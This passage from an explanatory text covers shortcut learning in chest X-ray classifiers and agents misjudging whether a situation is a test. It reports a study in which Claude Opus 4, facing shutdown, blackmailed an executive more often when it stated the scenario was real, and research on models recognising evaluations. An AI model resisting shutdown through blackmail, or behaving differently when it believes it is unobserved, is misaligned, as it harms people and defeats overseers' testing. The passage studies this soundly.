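The published counts give an $a$ of about 0.915 and a $b$ of about 0.201, so the AUROC is about 0.86. Networks could easily tell the two hospitals' images apart, since one identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals.

A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because there were only about 40 cases of pneumonia there. Zech and colleagues got better evidence of the cause by selecting training images so that only the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals differed between versions of the training set. When the rates were equal, the network performed about as well in Indiana as on images from the two hospitals. When one hospital's rate was ten times the other's, performance rose on images from the two hospitals but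 not in Indiana. As with the misleading backgrounds in Waterbirds, the extra accuracy depended on a cue that was useful only in the original data.

Networks performed worse at a new hospital in three of the five comparisons. Those trained on only NIH or only Mount Sinai images did worse on each other's images, but about as well on Indiana's as on their own hospital's.

An extreme version of the problem arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers who needed images quickly often took positive cases from one collection and negative cases from another. The labels for "has COVID-19" and "comes from the first collection" were then identical, just as those for "true" and "expected" were for truth probes trained only on conversations with allies. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that networks trained this way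 were almost perfect on held-out images from the same collections and much less accurate on images from elsewhere. Methods for identifying influential pixels highlighted text markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders, as well as the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues add that a good result at a new hospital doesn't prove that a network uses signs of disease. Suppose two hospitals both X-ray their sickest patients lying down. A network that responds to posture would do well at both, so testing it at the second wouldn't reveal the problem. But it would fail at a hospital where healthier patients also lie down.

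Both papers examined convolutional networks trained for a single diagnosis, so a hospital can't use their figures to predict how accurate a newer medical model will be.

### Agents that misjudge whether a situation is real

A software agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or running programs. It has to infer from text whether those actions will affect anyone. It could receive the same emails from a real company or from one that researchers invented for a test, so the text may not be enough to tell.

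In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version of the experiment, the instructions told the model to consider whether it was in a test before acting. Every run was a test, but the model sometimes stated in its written reasoning that the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of those runs, compared with 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was in a test.

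These figures show that the stated belief and the blackmail are associated, but not that one caused the other. Something else in a run could have influenced both, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that led to its action. Changing the activations that represent "this is a test" and measuring the effect on blackmail would give stronger evidence.

Models can often recognise tests, though not reliably. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, including records of agents at work. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may do better.

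Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time when real tests are rare. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. If one task in 1,000 is a test, the chance that a task is a test when the agent concludes that it is one is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.009.$$

So in more than 99% of the cases where the agent decided that nothing was at stake, it would be acting on real systems or real people. In a developer's laboratory, where nearly every task is a test, the same agent would almost always be right to conclude this. The difference is due to label shift, as with stop signs on motorways. An agent that mistakes a company's live server for part of an exercise may do things it would refuse to do if it knew the server was real.
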